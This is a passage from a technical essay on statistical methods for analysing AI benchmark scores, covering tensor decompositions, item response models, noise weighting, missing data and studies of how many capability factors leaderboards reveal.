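A more defensible repair is to average the items within categories that all the benchmarks share, such as calculation or factual recall. The third mode then consists of categories, and the order of the items no longer matters. Some evidence suggests that such categories can be meaningful, because items from different benchmarks can have something measurable in common. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates items on a common set of demands and uses the ratings to predict which items a model will answer correctly. On benchmarks left out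 of the fitting, the predictions for GPT-4o rank a random success above a random failure 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 40% for a predictor based on a numerical encoding of the items' text.

Grouping items into categories removes the differences between items within a category. Many cells will also be empty or based on only a few items, since a test of instruction following, for example, has few items on advanced chemistry. The components also depend on the analyst's choice of categories.

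The last repair drops the third mode and flattens the data into a table of models by items, with each column labeled by benchmark. Renumbering the items only reorders the columns, so the model components stay the same. The analyst loses the benchmark components and the core, and can compare benchmarks only after the fit, by looking at the loadings of their items. Benchmarks with many items also dominate the result. In the leaderboard table, MMLU-Pro would supply 57% of the columns and IF-Eval less than 3%.

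### Models made for nested items

Flattening is better known in statistics as simultaneous component analysis. Let X_j be the table of scores on benchmark j, with a row for each model and a column for each item. The method fits

X_j = T P_jᵀ + E_j

to all the benchmarks at once by least squares. T contains the component scores of the models and is the same for every benchmark. P_j contains the loadings of benchmark j's own items, and E_j the errors. The loading matrices can differ freely and need not have the same number of rows.

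*Common and Distinct Components in Data Fusion* (Smilde, Måge and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a principal component analysis of the flattened table, which three-way analysts call Tucker1. Tucker1 is a Tucker model that compresses only one mode, here the AI models. The paper suggests dividing each block of data by the square root of its sum of squares so that the largest block doesn't dominate.

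Despite its name, the method isn't designed to find components common to all benchmarks. Smilde and colleagues point out that T mixes common variation with variation found in only one benchmark, so a component may reflect a single large benchmark. The components can also be rotated freely. Smilde and colleagues describe a method that uses this freedom to separate the two kinds of variation. For two benchmarks, it rotates the components towards a pattern in which one has loadings on both benchmarks and each of the others has loadings on only one.

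The bifactor model has this pattern from the start. In the version that Hardy and colleagues chose for the leaderboard data, the probability that model i answers item k correctly is

σ(a_k0 · θ_i0 + a_k1 · θ_i,j(k) − b_k),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns any number into a probability. The model's general ability is θ_i0. The label j(k) is the benchmark that contains item k, and θ_i,j(k) is the model's additional ability on that benchmark. The item has a difficulty b_k and two discriminations, a_k0 and a_k1, for the general and the specific ability. Only the general ability is shared across benchmarks. With six benchmarks, each model has seven abilities, and an item's number is irrelevant because the item brings its own parameters and its own label.

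The standard model assumes all the factors are uncorrelated, so an ability that matters for two of the six benchmarks, such as mathematics, has no factor of its own. *Exact Exploratory Bi-factor Analysis* (2024) relaxes this assumption by letting the specific factors correlate with each other, though not with the general one. It also estimates the groups of items from the data, so an evaluator could check whether items group by benchmark.

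PARAFAC2 keeps components for the benchmarks without matching any items. Kiers, ten Berge and Bro (1999) discuss it for sets of data tables that share their variables but whose observation units are not comparable and may differ in number. If AI models take the place of the variables and items the place of the units, this describes benchmark data well. The model is

X_j ≈ A D_j B_jᵀ, with B_jᵀB_j the same for every benchmark.

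A contains the weights of the AI models and is shared across benchmarks. D_j is a diagonal matrix that sets how strongly each component counts in benchmark j. B_j has one row for each item in benchmark j, whereas CP decomposition uses the same B for every benchmark.

According to *Probabilistic PARAFAC2* (2018), without the condition on B_jᵀB_j the model would be as flexible as a principal component analysis of the flattened table, and its solution would not be unique. Renumbering the items of benchmark j reorders the rows of B_j and leaves A, D_j and the fit unchanged. The condition still holds, because each entry of B_jᵀB_j is a sum over those items and doesn't depend on their order. The three-model example fits exactly with two components under either numbering.

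However, PARAFAC2 requires the overlap between any two components to be the same in every benchmark. Suppose that in one benchmark the questions that need the most calculation also need the most knowledge, while in another the calculation questions need hardly any knowledge. The overlap between a calculation component and a knowledge component would then differ between the benchmarks. There's no obvious reason why benchmarks by different developers should meet the requirement. Still, *An AO-ADMM approach to constraining PARAFAC2 on all modes* (2021) notes that the method has found meaningful patterns in data that only roughly meet it.

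The usual procedure for fitting PARAFAC2 gets around the nesting by replacing each benchmark's items with a few weighted combinations of them, one per component. As *PARAFAC2-based Coupled Matrix and Tensor Factorizations with Constraints* (2024) explains, one can write B_j as P_j B, where B is the same for all benchmarks and the columns of P_j are perpendicular and of length 1. Multiplying X_j by P_j gives the combinations for benchmark j. With three components, the 531 items of IF-Eval become three columns, and so do the 11,864 items of MMLU-Pro. The results form a complete array, and the procedure fits an ordinary CP model to it, updating P_j as it goes. The third mode therefore consists of combinations that the procedure constructs to correspond across benchmarks.

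*Four Simultaneous Component Models for the Analysis of Multivariate Time Series* (Timmerman and Kiers, 2003) treats simultaneous component analysis and PARAFAC2 as members of one family. Its data are repeated measurements of several people, where one person's tenth measurement need not correspond to another's. Its four models differ in how much the variances and correlations of the components may vary from person to person.

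### Evaluation data that are crossed

Some evaluation data need no such construction. If models answer the same items in several languages, item 17 is the same question in every language, and renumbering the items changes nothing of substance. The MGSM data of Dhar and colleagues form an array of 102 models, 250 items and 11 languages. They also tested 103 models on 400 items of Global MMLU, a translated version of MMLU, in 7 languages. Together the two arrays have 568,900 cells, which matches the number of responses they report, so no cells are empty.

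Translated data can also have a fourth mode, the translation method. For *mmPISA-bench*, Sapenov and Savelka (2026) used 25 questions from PISA, the OECD's international school tests, in 43 languages, each in both an official human translation and a machine translation. But they tested only two models, far too few to look for capability factors.

How closely a translated item matches the original depends partly on the translator. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) tested 25 models on identical items in English, in a human translation and in a translation by a language model. Scores were higher on the language model's translation than on the human one in all 23 combinations of benchmark and language. On the reading test Belebele, for example, scores averaged 98.8% in English, 97.7% in the language model's translation and 94.1% in the human translation. A language component fitted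 to such data may therefore partly reflect who translated the items.

Items can also be mismatched across languages. MMMLU, another translated MMLU, has no item identifiers that match across languages, so *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) pairs the versions by row position within each subject and uses items whose answer letter agrees in all six languages. One missing row in one language would shift every later item in that subject and bring back the renumbering problem.

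Prompt templates are another suitable mode. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, ran 15 open models on the roughly 14,000 items of MMLU under each of 100 templates and released the graded answers, about 21 million in total. The items are still nested in MMLU's 57 subjects, but they are crossed with the models and templates. Averaging over the items of each subject gives a smaller array of 15 models, 100 templates and 57 subjects, which is also fully crossed.

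The same paper uses older data on BIG-bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks with 136 to 188 prompts each. The prompts differ between tasks, so prompt 17 in one task does not correspond to prompt 17 in another, the same problem as with question 17.

The largest public dataset of this kind is probably DOVE. Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025), in *DOVE*, drew 100 items from each of 78 datasets and varied five features of the prompt:

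- the symbols that label the answer options (6 versions)
- the separator between the options (7)
- the order of the options (6)
- the phrasing of the instructions (13)
- the number of worked examples, none or five (2)

All combinations make 6,552 prompts per item, and DOVE has more than 250 million model outputs. An analyst could treat the prompt as one mode or give each feature its own, which makes a seven-way array with models and items. Habba and colleagues wrote 13 phrasings for each dataset, so the fourth phrasing for one dataset may not correspond to the fourth for another. DOVE covers only five models, so it is much better suited to studying prompts than to finding capability factors.

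Judges form a crossed mode if they all grade the same answers. Maia Polo and colleagues came close by having one judge model grade four models' answers under 100 grading prompts.

Repeated runs usually do not form a real mode either, because run 3 of one model has no connection with run 3 of another. The run numbers are then as arbitrary as item numbers, even though running every model five times on every item fills a complete array. Runs form a real mode only if each number stands for something all the models share, such as the same random selection of worked examples in the prompt. Otherwise they are replicates, which an evaluator can average or use to estimate noise.

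## What least squares assumes about errors in evaluation scores

HOSVD and alternating least squares both measure fit by the sum of squared errors. This keeps the computation simple, but it is the best criterion only if the errors in the scores meet certain conditions.

### The normal distribution behind the squares

Suppose that each observed score x is a fitted value m plus an error, and that the errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and the same variance σ² in every cell. The likelihood of a set of fitted values is the probability density they give to the observed scores, multiplied over all N cells. Its negative logarithm is

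(1/2σ²) · Σ (x − m)² + (N/2) · log(2πσ²).

Only the first term depends on the fitted values, and σ is the same everywhere, so maximizing the likelihood means minimizing the sum of squares. Hong, Kolda and Duersch (2018) derive this for CP decomposition in *Generalized Canonical Polyadic Tensor Decomposition*, and the same argument applies to a Tucker model. They also warn that the sum of squares alone is not strictly a likelihood, which matters when choosing the ranks with the Bayesian information criterion.

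The assumed independence is conditional on the fitted values. Two benchmarks can be highly correlated because they draw on the same ability, as long as luck on one is unrelated to luck on the other.

Least squares can still give sensible answers when these conditions fail. Normality matters least, because an average over many items is close to normal. Unequal variances, a curved relation between ability and score, and dependent errors can do more harm.

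### Short tests and long tests

If a model has probability p of answering each of n items correctly, independently of the others, its accuracy has variance p(1 − p)/n. The table gives the standard error, which is the square root of this variance, in percentage points.

| True accuracy | 30 items | 250 items | 14,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.1 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 5.5 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| 98% | 2.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

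At 50% accuracy, a score on 30 items has 467 times the variance of a score on 14,000 items. An unweighted fit still penalizes a five-point error equally in both.

Dividing each column by its standard deviation doesn't help, because it doesn't change the share of the variance that comes from noise. If the scores on both tests have a standard deviation of 15 points across models, noise makes up 37% of the variance on the short test and less than 0.1% on the long one, both before and after the division.

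The binomial formula is itself an approximation. If a model always gets the same half of the items right, it scores 50% on every run, with no error between runs. The formula then describes how much the score would change if the developers had drawn other items from the same pool.

Unequal noise also distorts the components. Suppose two benchmarks measure the same ability equally strongly, and the ability contributes a variance of 1 to each. The first has no noise and the second has noise with a variance of 1, so their total variances are 1 and 2 and their covariance is 1. The first principal component gives the noisy benchmark 1.62 times the weight of the clean one, although the best estimate of the ability would use only the clean one. If both had noise with a variance of 0.5, the weights would be equal.

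Adding more models would not correct the weights in this example. More generally, *Heteroskedastic PCA* (2018) shows that ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) can converge to the wrong components when noise variances differ. According to *Towards a Theoretical Analysis of PCA for Heteroscedastic Data* (2016), the accuracy of PCA often depends most on the largest noise variance in the data. A few very short tests could therefore make the components inaccurate even if the other scores are precise.

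HOSVD has the same problem because it applies the same calculation to each unfolding. The noise inflates the diagonal of the table of inner products between rows, so one remedy is to set the diagonal to zero before computing the components. *Heteroskedastic PCA* improves on this by repeatedly re-estimating the diagonal from the low-rank fit. *Estimating Higher-Order Mixed Memberships* (2022) cautions that even the improved method may fail at high noise levels when applied to each unfolding separately, because doing so ignores the tensor structure.

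### Weighting and its limits

The more direct remedy is to divide each squared error by the variance of its cell. If the variance differs only between benchmarks, the analyst only needs to divide each benchmark's scores by their standard error, fit an ordinary Tucker model, and then multiply that benchmark's weights by the same standard error. The division is a mode product with an invertible matrix, so it leaves the multilinear rank unchanged.

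When the variance also depends on the accuracy in each cell, no such rescaling works, and singular value decomposition no longer gives the best fit, even for a two-way table. Ritscher and Llosa-Vite (2026), in *Heteroskedastic Canonical Polyadic Tensor Decomposition*, fit a weighted CP model instead. They update one factor matrix at a time, as in alternating least squares, but solve a separate small weighted regression for each row. In an evaluation, each AI model would get its own regression, with one unknown per component.

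If a model answers all 30 items correctly, its estimated binomial variance is zero and its score would get infinite weight, so the variance should come from the fitted accuracy or a slightly smoothed score. Binomial weights can also be too extreme, because item sampling is only one source of error. If the choice of prompt adds an error of 3 points regardless of test length, the variance of the 30-item score is about 10 times that of the 14,000-item score, instead of 467 times. Using binomial weights alone would in effect fit the long benchmark and ignore the short one.

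Weighting samples by the inverse of their noise variance gives a sample with twice the variance half the weight. *Optimally Weighted PCA for High-Dimensional Heteroscedastic Data* (2018) proves that this isn't the best choice for recovering components from large noisy datasets, even when the variances are correct. According to *HePPCAT* (2021), the best weights for any single component lie between the inverse variance and the square of that inverse, so noisy samples should usually get even less weight than inverse-variance weighting gives them.

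If the variances are unknown, an analyst can estimate them along with the scores. Ritscher and Llosa-Vite model the precision, or inverse variance, as a separate low-rank tensor, and alternate between fitting the mean and fitting the precision. Once the fitted mean matches a cell exactly, raising that cell's precision increases the likelihood without limit, so the method needs a penalty to prevent this. Evaluators usually know how many items each benchmark has, so they can calculate much of the variance and need to estimate only the rest.

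### One ability, two components

A score can't fall below 0 or rise above 1, so equal gains in ability can't keep producing equal gains in accuracy. Item response theory (IRT) accounts for this when modelling test answers. In its simplest version, a model with ability θ answers an item of difficulty b correctly with probability σ(θ − b), where σ is the logistic curve from the bifactor model, not a standard deviation. The curve is steepest at 50% and flattens towards both ends. Extra parameters can let items differ in discrimination, or raise the curve's lower end from 0 to the success rate of guessing.

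Take three models with abilities −2, 0 and 2, and three benchmarks whose items have difficulties −2, 0 and 2. The expected accuracies are:

| Ability | Easy benchmark | Medium benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

With each benchmark's average over the models subtracted, the first component accounts for 95% of the sum of squares and the second for 5%. A single ability produced the whole table, and the second component appears because the easy and hard benchmarks space the models differently. The middle model scores close to the strongest on the easy benchmark and close to the weakest on the hard one. The second component has weights of −0.71, 0 and 0.71 on the easy, medium and hard benchmarks, so it could be mistaken for a special talent for hard problems. The weakest and strongest models have the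 same positive weight on it, and the middle model has a negative one.

The logit, log(p/(1 − p)), inverts the logistic curve. Each logit in this table equals θ − b, so after centring, every benchmark's column is −2, 0, 2 and one component explains all the variation.

Adding test items would shrink the sampling noise but leave the false component unchanged, so the false second factor would be more likely to pass a significance test. With 100 items per benchmark, the expected squared sampling errors over the nine cells sum to 0.012, less than half of the component's 0.026.

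Larger tables have more such components. If abilities and difficulties are all different, a square table of these probabilities has full rank. A table of 30 models on 30 benchmarks would therefore have rank 30 even with only one underlying ability, though most of its components would be tiny. Lee and Wang (2021), in *Beyond the Signs*, show the same effect in three dimensions. They apply a logistic curve to every entry of a 30 × 30 × 30 tensor of CP rank 3, and the number of components needed to approximate the result rises rapidly as the curve gets steeper. Huang and Gu (2026), whose logistic factor model is meant for language models' right and wrong answers, call this "rank inflation" in *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference*.

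Psychologists encountered this problem long ago when they factor-analysed individual test items. Suppose 80% of people answer an easy item correctly and 20% answer a hard one correctly, and everyone who gets the hard one right also gets the easy one right. A single ability explains these answers perfectly, yet the two items have a correlation of only 0.25. Two items of equal difficulty could have a correlation of 1. Items therefore correlate most strongly with others of similar difficulty, and the analysis groups them into "difficulty factors". *Comparative Accuracy of Five Indices of Dimensionality of Binary Items*, an older technical report, describes the effect as common knowledge.

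The standard remedy was the tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that a normally distributed trait underlies each item and estimates the correlation between the traits. In the example, this correlation is 1. Mislevy (1985), in *Recent Developments in the Factor Analysis of Categorical Variables*, notes that exploratory work on right-or-wrong items had until recently been limited to unweighted analyses of such correlations, despite their known shortcomings. Difficulty factors don't appear in every dataset. *Dimensionality Assessment*, a guide to checking how many traits a test measures, still presents linear factor analysis of right-or-wrong items, partly because it is "not always problematic".

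### What the logit changes in real scores

On real data, the logit can change the factors in unexpected ways. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* analyses 4,395 open models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard. Because these subtasks are multiple-choice, the thesis corrects for guessing before taking the logit. It replaces each score p with log((p − c)/(1 − p)), where c is the accuracy of random guessing, apart from a constant shift and scale for each subtask.

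A five-factor model fit the transformed scores better than the raw scores on conventional indices. The root mean square error of approximation, a measure of misfit, fell from 0.088 to 0.062. In the raw scores, the largest factor explained 72% of the variance the subtasks share, and the next explained 16%. In the transformed scores, the three largest explained 41%, 37% and 14%. The transform therefore broke up a dominant factor here, whereas it removed an unnecessary one in the example above.

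The logit version without model size divides the variance in nearly the same way as the version with size built in, so most of the change seems to come from the transform. The thesis instead attributes the dominant factor to model size and presents building size in as the fix. The percentages of variance also depend on how the software rotates the factors, so they don't show that there are two large abilities.

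The logit transform does not work for every score. A score of 0 or 1 has an infinite logit, and with the correction for guessing, a score below chance has no logit. A model that guesses on every question will score below chance about half the time, so the analyst has to replace such scores with some arbitrary value.

The logit transform also magnifies noise at the extremes. On a 30-item test, going from 15 to 16 correct answers raises the logit by 0.13, while going from 28 to 29 raises it by 0.73. The variance of a logit is approximately 1/(n p(1 − p)), which is smallest at 50% accuracy and grows towards both ends, the reverse of the pattern for raw accuracy. An unweighted fit to logits is therefore influenced most by the noisiest scores, those near 0% and 100%.

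The logit also doesn't make every benchmark's scores linear in ability. It works exactly in the example because all the items in a benchmark are equally difficult. If half of the items instead had difficulty −4 and half had difficulty 4, raising ability from 0 to 2 would add 0.23 to the logit of the overall score, while raising it from 4 to 6 would add 1.66. If benchmarks differ in how widely their items' difficulties are spread, some curvature remains after the transform.

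Lee and Wang's method does not require choosing a curve to relate underlying values to scores. As long as the curve rises, a score exceeds a given cutoff exactly when the underlying value exceeds a corresponding cutoff. The method makes a tensor for each of a series of cutoffs, recording whether each score is above or below it, then fits a low-rank pattern to each tensor and averages the results. This recovers the expected scores well, but it gives a separate set of components for every cutoff, so it is a poor way to identify capabilities.

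### A benchmark's own quirks

A benchmark's score also reflects things that no other benchmark measures, such as an odd answer format or a batch of wrong answer keys. The common factor model gives this unique variance a place of its own. It describes the scores of a model on all the benchmarks as

x = Lf + e,

where f contains the model's common factors, L the loadings, and e one error per benchmark, each with its own variance. The errors are uncorrelated, so the common factors alone have to account for the correlations between benchmarks.

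Suppose four benchmarks all correlate at 0.5 with one another, and a fifth is uncorrelated with any of them. In principal component analysis, the first component explains half of the total variance, and the second, which consists of the fifth benchmark alone, explains 20%. If the fifth benchmark tested instruction following, the analyst might report instruction following as a second capability. A common factor analysis finds one factor, gives the fifth benchmark a loading of zero, and counts all of that benchmark's variance as unique.

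The first component also overstates what the other four benchmarks have in common. It explains 62.5% of their variance, while the common factor explains 50%, because the component includes part of each benchmark's unique variance. The difference shrinks as similar benchmarks are added, and with 40 benchmarks the component would explain 51%.

Unique variance can include real skill as well as noise. Instruction following may be a real skill that only the fifth benchmark measures, but a factor analysis of these scores can't distinguish such a skill from a quirk of the test. Adding another benchmark of the same skill would show whether the two benchmarks have anything in common.

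A least-squares Tucker model shares a weakness with principal component analysis: it can use a component to fit large variation that appears in only one benchmark. The stochastic version of three-mode factor analysis, which dates from the last part of Tucker's 1966 paper, adds the missing error terms. It treats the AI models as a random sample and each combination of benchmark and harness as a variable with its own unique variance. The loadings still have Tucker structure because they are built from the benchmark components, the harness components and the core.

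With 50 benchmarks, 4 harnesses and ranks (3, 3, 2), there are 200 variables and 600 loadings, but 176 parameters determine all the loadings. The unique variances add another 200 parameters. The method estimates how abilities vary across a population of AI models, not separate weights for each model, so it needs a large, representative sample of models.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* gives two reasons to doubt that language models form such a population. Developers may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and the set of models in use changes much faster than a human population does.

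### Errors that come in groups

Suppose a harness misreads the answer format of one family of models on six benchmarks, lowering each model's score by ten points on each benchmark. Like a component, this error is a product of two sets of weights, one that selects the family and another that selects the six benchmarks. Independent errors of the same size would be spread thinly over many components, but this error is concentrated in one, and a better fit would only capture it more accurately.

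Shared items cause a milder version of the problem. All models answer the same questions, so a benchmark that happens to contain easy ones raises every score, and centring removes that shift. If the questions happen to suit one developer's models, centring doesn't remove the advantage. Errors are also dependent across related models. Twenty fine-tuned copies of one base model inherit many of its mistakes, but least squares counts them as twenty separate pieces of evidence.

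An analyst can keep only one model from each family, or use a factor model that lets the errors of particular benchmarks correlate. Both methods require knowing which errors are correlated. An analyst can't tell from the scores alone whether a group of models shares a weakness or a faulty harness, but can find out by rerunning a few of the models under another harness.

### Scores missing for a reason

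Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data. Values are missing completely at random when the chance of a gap is unrelated to the data. They are missing at random, a weaker condition, when the chance depends only on information the analyst has, such as a model's release date. They are missing not at random when the chance depends on the unseen value itself.

Many theoretical guarantees cover only the first kind. Huang and Gu, for instance, assume that every cell has the same chance of being observed. Public score tables violate this assumption because their gaps depend on the age of the models and tests.

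Gaps of this sort need not bias a fit to the observed cells. If evaluators skip an easy test because they expect a strong model to pass it, their decision depends on the expected score and not on chance variation in a particular run. The fit can still recover the components if its form is right and enough models and benchmarks overlap. However, each benchmark's observed scores come mostly from models of its own era, so centring the columns on their observed averages subtracts a different level of ability from each one. The fit should therefore estimate the benchmark averages together with the components.

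Selective reporting is worse. Suppose a developer's model is exactly level with a rival on ten benchmarks, and the rival's scores are known precisely, while the developer's each have an independent error of 3 points. If the developer publishes only its five best results relative to the rival, those scores will be 2.2 points too high on average. A low-rank fit will then extend that advantage to the five unpublished benchmarks.

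One remedy weights each observed cell by the inverse of its chance of being observed, so a cell with a 10% chance gets a weight of 10. *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026) uses such weights for human votes between pairs of models, where popular models appear in far more comparisons than others. An arena's operators know how it pairs models, but nobody outside a company knows how likely it is to publish a bad result. The weights also can't help with cells that had no chance of being observed, such as a 2019 language model's score on a test for software agents.

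A better solution is to run every model on the same benchmarks and keep all the results public. The Open LLM Leaderboard did this with six benchmarks, and its results were permanent, so submitters couldn't withdraw poor ones. Of its 4,576 models, only 181 had incomplete results on BIG-Bench Hard, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* found no link between the missing results and a model's size, date or performance.

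### Decompositions built on a likelihood

Instead of correcting the scores before a least-squares fit, an analyst can change the loss function. For an answer x that is 0 or 1, Hong and colleagues use

log(1 + e^m) − x · m,

where m is the fitted logit from a low-rank tensor. This is the negative log-likelihood of a single right or wrong answer. The fit adds it up over the observed cells and leaves the missing ones out.

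If a benchmark score x is an average over n items, multiplying the same loss by n gives the binomial loss. This loss accounts for test length, keeps each fitted accuracy p between 0 and 1, and allows scores of exactly 0 or 1 without adjustment. Each cell carries information n p(1 − p) about its logit, so long tests and mid-range scores have the most weight in the fit.

Wang and Li (2018), in *Learning from Binary Multiway Data*, object to fitting right-or-wrong data by least squares because the predictions can fall outside 0 to 1 and because swapping the codes for right and wrong changes the decomposition. Centring the data over models removes the second problem, since the swap then only reverses every sign, but the predictions can still fall outside 0 to 1.

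They also describe a paradox of binary data. Suppose each model answers every item below its ability correctly and every item above it wrongly. Doubling all the fitted logits then always improves the likelihood, so the estimates grow without limit. Some randomness in the answers is necessary to measure how far apart the abilities are. Wang and Li keep the estimates finite by capping the size of the logits at a value the analyst has to choose.

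Judges often grade on a scale, such as 1 to 5, where the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 4 to 5. Lee and Wang (2020), in *Tensor denoising and completion based on ordinal observations*, model such grades by giving each cell an underlying value θ, and these values follow a Tucker model. The probability of a grade of ℓ or lower is f(b_ℓ − θ), where f is a rising curve such as the logistic and the cutoffs b_ℓ separate the grades. The method can estimate the cutoffs from the data, so the grades need not be equally spaced. If all three modes grow equally and the ranks stay fixed, the mean squared error in θ falls with the square of their length, so doubling every mode cuts it to about a quarter. Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, use a similar likelihood with a CP model for ratings by people and automated judges.

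These methods are harder to fit. *Streaming Generalized Canonical Polyadic Tensor Decompositions* (2021) points out that loss functions other than squared error lack the structure that makes alternating least squares possible, so the software generally has to use gradient-based optimisation. For binary data, *Sparse Logistic Tensor Decomposition for Binary Data* (2021) instead replaces the logistic loss at each step with a quadratic function that lies above it and touches it at the current estimate. Minimising this function is an ordinary least-squares CP problem, and repeating the step lowers the logistic loss.

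The components can also be harder to interpret. Hong and colleagues note that components on the logit scale can cancel one another, and that one component can raise the chance of success in some cells and lower it in others. They offer a version based on the odds, p/(1 − p), with no negative weights, so a component can only raise the chance of success. That might suit abilities, but no component could then represent a model doing worse than its overall level suggests.

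A binomial likelihood assumes that all items in a cell are equally difficult and leaves out prompt effects, so it gives long benchmarks too much weight unless the analyst adds an extra variance term. It does not correct for faulty harnesses or selective reporting, and on multiple-choice tests it needs a lower limit on the success probability to account for guessing.

### When least squares is good enough

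*Data Understanding Survey* (2025), a review of tensor methods, describes the normal assumption as appropriate in many situations but unsuitable for strongly non-normal data. Least squares suits some evaluation data. If every score lies between 30% and 70% and every cell is an average over the same number of items, the largest binomial standard error is only 9% greater than the smallest. With several hundred items per cell, the errors are also close to normal.

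The curve matters little in this range too. If the abilities and difficulties in the earlier example are −0.5, 0 and 0.5 instead of −2, 0 and 2, the accuracies run from 27% to 73% and the second component's share drops from 5% to less than 0.1%. A logistic model would give almost the same components but would take more work.

Crossed designs come closest to these conditions, since a benchmark that every model takes in several languages or under several prompts has the same number of items in each cell. Tables of public benchmark scores often combine short and long tests, so they are further from these conditions. The strongest models may also be near 100% on the older benchmarks while the weakest are near zero on the newer ones.

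## How many factors analyses of leaderboards find

Most evidence on the number of factors comes from studies of public leaderboards. These studies all analyse two-way tables of models and benchmarks, so each reports one number of factors instead of one per mode. Some find one factor, others find two or three, and *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) finds eight in a sample of 60 models.

### From three factors to one

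The first such study was *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023). It analyzed the scores of 29 language models from 2020 to early 2023 on 27 tasks from HELM, a large public test suite. The models included GPT-3 and several versions of InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further to follow instructions. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56.

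The Hull method, which chooses the number of factors by balancing the factor model's fit against its simplicity, gave three. These were interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word of a text) and reasoning. They explain 82% of the variance, and their pairwise correlations range from 0.22 to 0.51.

The factor model fits badly. Its root mean square error of approximation is 0.26, while the usual limit for an acceptable fit is 0.10, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Burnell and colleagues expected a poor fit with so few language models, so they repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples. The Bayesian analysis also gave three factors, with mostly the same tasks on each.

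Both analyses use the same 29 models, though, and a few of them dominate the results. On the reasoning factor, two versions of the largest InstructGPT model score 3.58 and 3.11 and together account for 78% of the sum of squared scores. No other model scores above 1.04. On the language modelling factor, the smallest InstructGPT model scores −4.00 and accounts for 56% of the sum of squared scores. The reasoning and language modelling factors therefore largely describe how a few OpenAI models differed from other developers' models in 2022.

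Ilić and Gignac (2023) used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, published in the journal *Intelligence*. They started with the 3,862 models then on the Open LLM Leaderboard and removed redundant ones, leaving 591 with scores on 12 tests. They specified the factors in advance rather than deriving them from the data, using a theory of human intelligence that distinguishes abilities such as fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, and reading and writing.

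No version with all these separate abilities fitted acceptably. The one that did fit has a general factor behind all 12 tests and a smaller factor that combines reading and writing with specialist knowledge. The general factor has an average loading of 0.81 and explains 65.6% of the variance. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite the same study for a figure of 85%, but that can't be a share of the total variance. The share of a test's variance that a factor explains is the square of the test's loading. The square of a loading between 0 and 1 is no larger than the loading itself, so an average loading of 0.81 allows 81% at most.

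### A general factor and a developer's priorities

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers newer models and harder tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, started from the 39 benchmarks in its overall capability index. It kept only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. After a logit transform, it filled in missing scores with weighted averages of the five nearest neighbours, then ran a principal component analysis. The first component explains about half the variance, and all its weights are positive.

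Epoch AI used parallel analysis to compare the components with those of random data of the same shape. The first is far larger than anything in the random data, the second is borderline, and the others are consistent with noise. The second component has positive weights on agentic tasks, in which a model uses a computer or other tools over many steps, and negative weights on vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains the title. The five that score lowest are all from OpenAI, so the component could equally describe OpenAI's priorities.

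Filling in missing scores may have helped this component reach the borderline, because an average of similar cases is more regular than a real score would be. Random data lack this regularity unless the analyst removes the same entries and fills them in the same way.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found only one factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. The study fitted a common factor model and chose the number of factors by parallel analysis. The factor explains 75% of the variance, and every benchmark's loading on it is above 0.76.

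One study, based on the suspicion that standard benchmarks miss basic abilities, adapted three tests from clinical neuropsychology and gave them to ten models. In one test, the model searches boxes for hidden tokens and must avoid reopening empty ones. On the harder image version, several models scored near zero even though they could see all their earlier moves, while people averaged 0.88 from memory. Adding a text description to the image raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99, although the text contained no new information. A factor analysis of benchmarks without such a task could not detect this weakness.

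### The case for two factors

Zeng and Papailiopoulos make the most detailed case for two factors, using their table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks with 23.3% of the cells filled. They filled in the rest with Soft-Impute, which alternates between fitting a low-rank table and putting the observed scores back, and chose the rank by cross-validation. Rank 2 gave the lowest error on the held-out scores, for both raw scores and logits.

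This result could have come from copying scores between related models, since many models have a close relative in the table. To check, they predicted a third of the scores of each of the 17 newest models, using only the rest of that model's scores and the older models' scores. On logits, rank 2 still gave the lowest error. On raw scores, the errors at ranks 1, 2 and 3 were too close to tell apart.

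To avoid missing data, they also looked for groups of models with complete scores on the same benchmarks, centred each column, and computed how much variance the leading components explain.

| Benchmarks | Models | First component | First two components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% |

Two components explain over 90% of the variance in every table, but tables this small can have few others. After centring, a table of six models has at most five components, however many benchmarks it includes. If the scores were pure noise with the same variance everywhere, two components would still explain about two thirds of the variance in the six-model table and more than 60% in each of the others.

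The first component is clearly too large to be noise, but the evidence for the second is weaker. In the six-model table, the first component leaves 10.4% of the variance unexplained, and the second explains 6.3 points of that, or 61%. If the remaining variance were pure noise, the largest of the four remaining components would explain just under half of it on average. That share would be higher if some benchmarks had noisier scores than others, which is likely here because Zeng and Papailiopoulos did not standardise the columns. In the 42-model table, the second component explains 7.2 of the remaining 9.6 points, which is harder to attribute to chance. But that table has only four benchmarks, so the quirks of a single test could be responsible.

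### What BenchPress predicts

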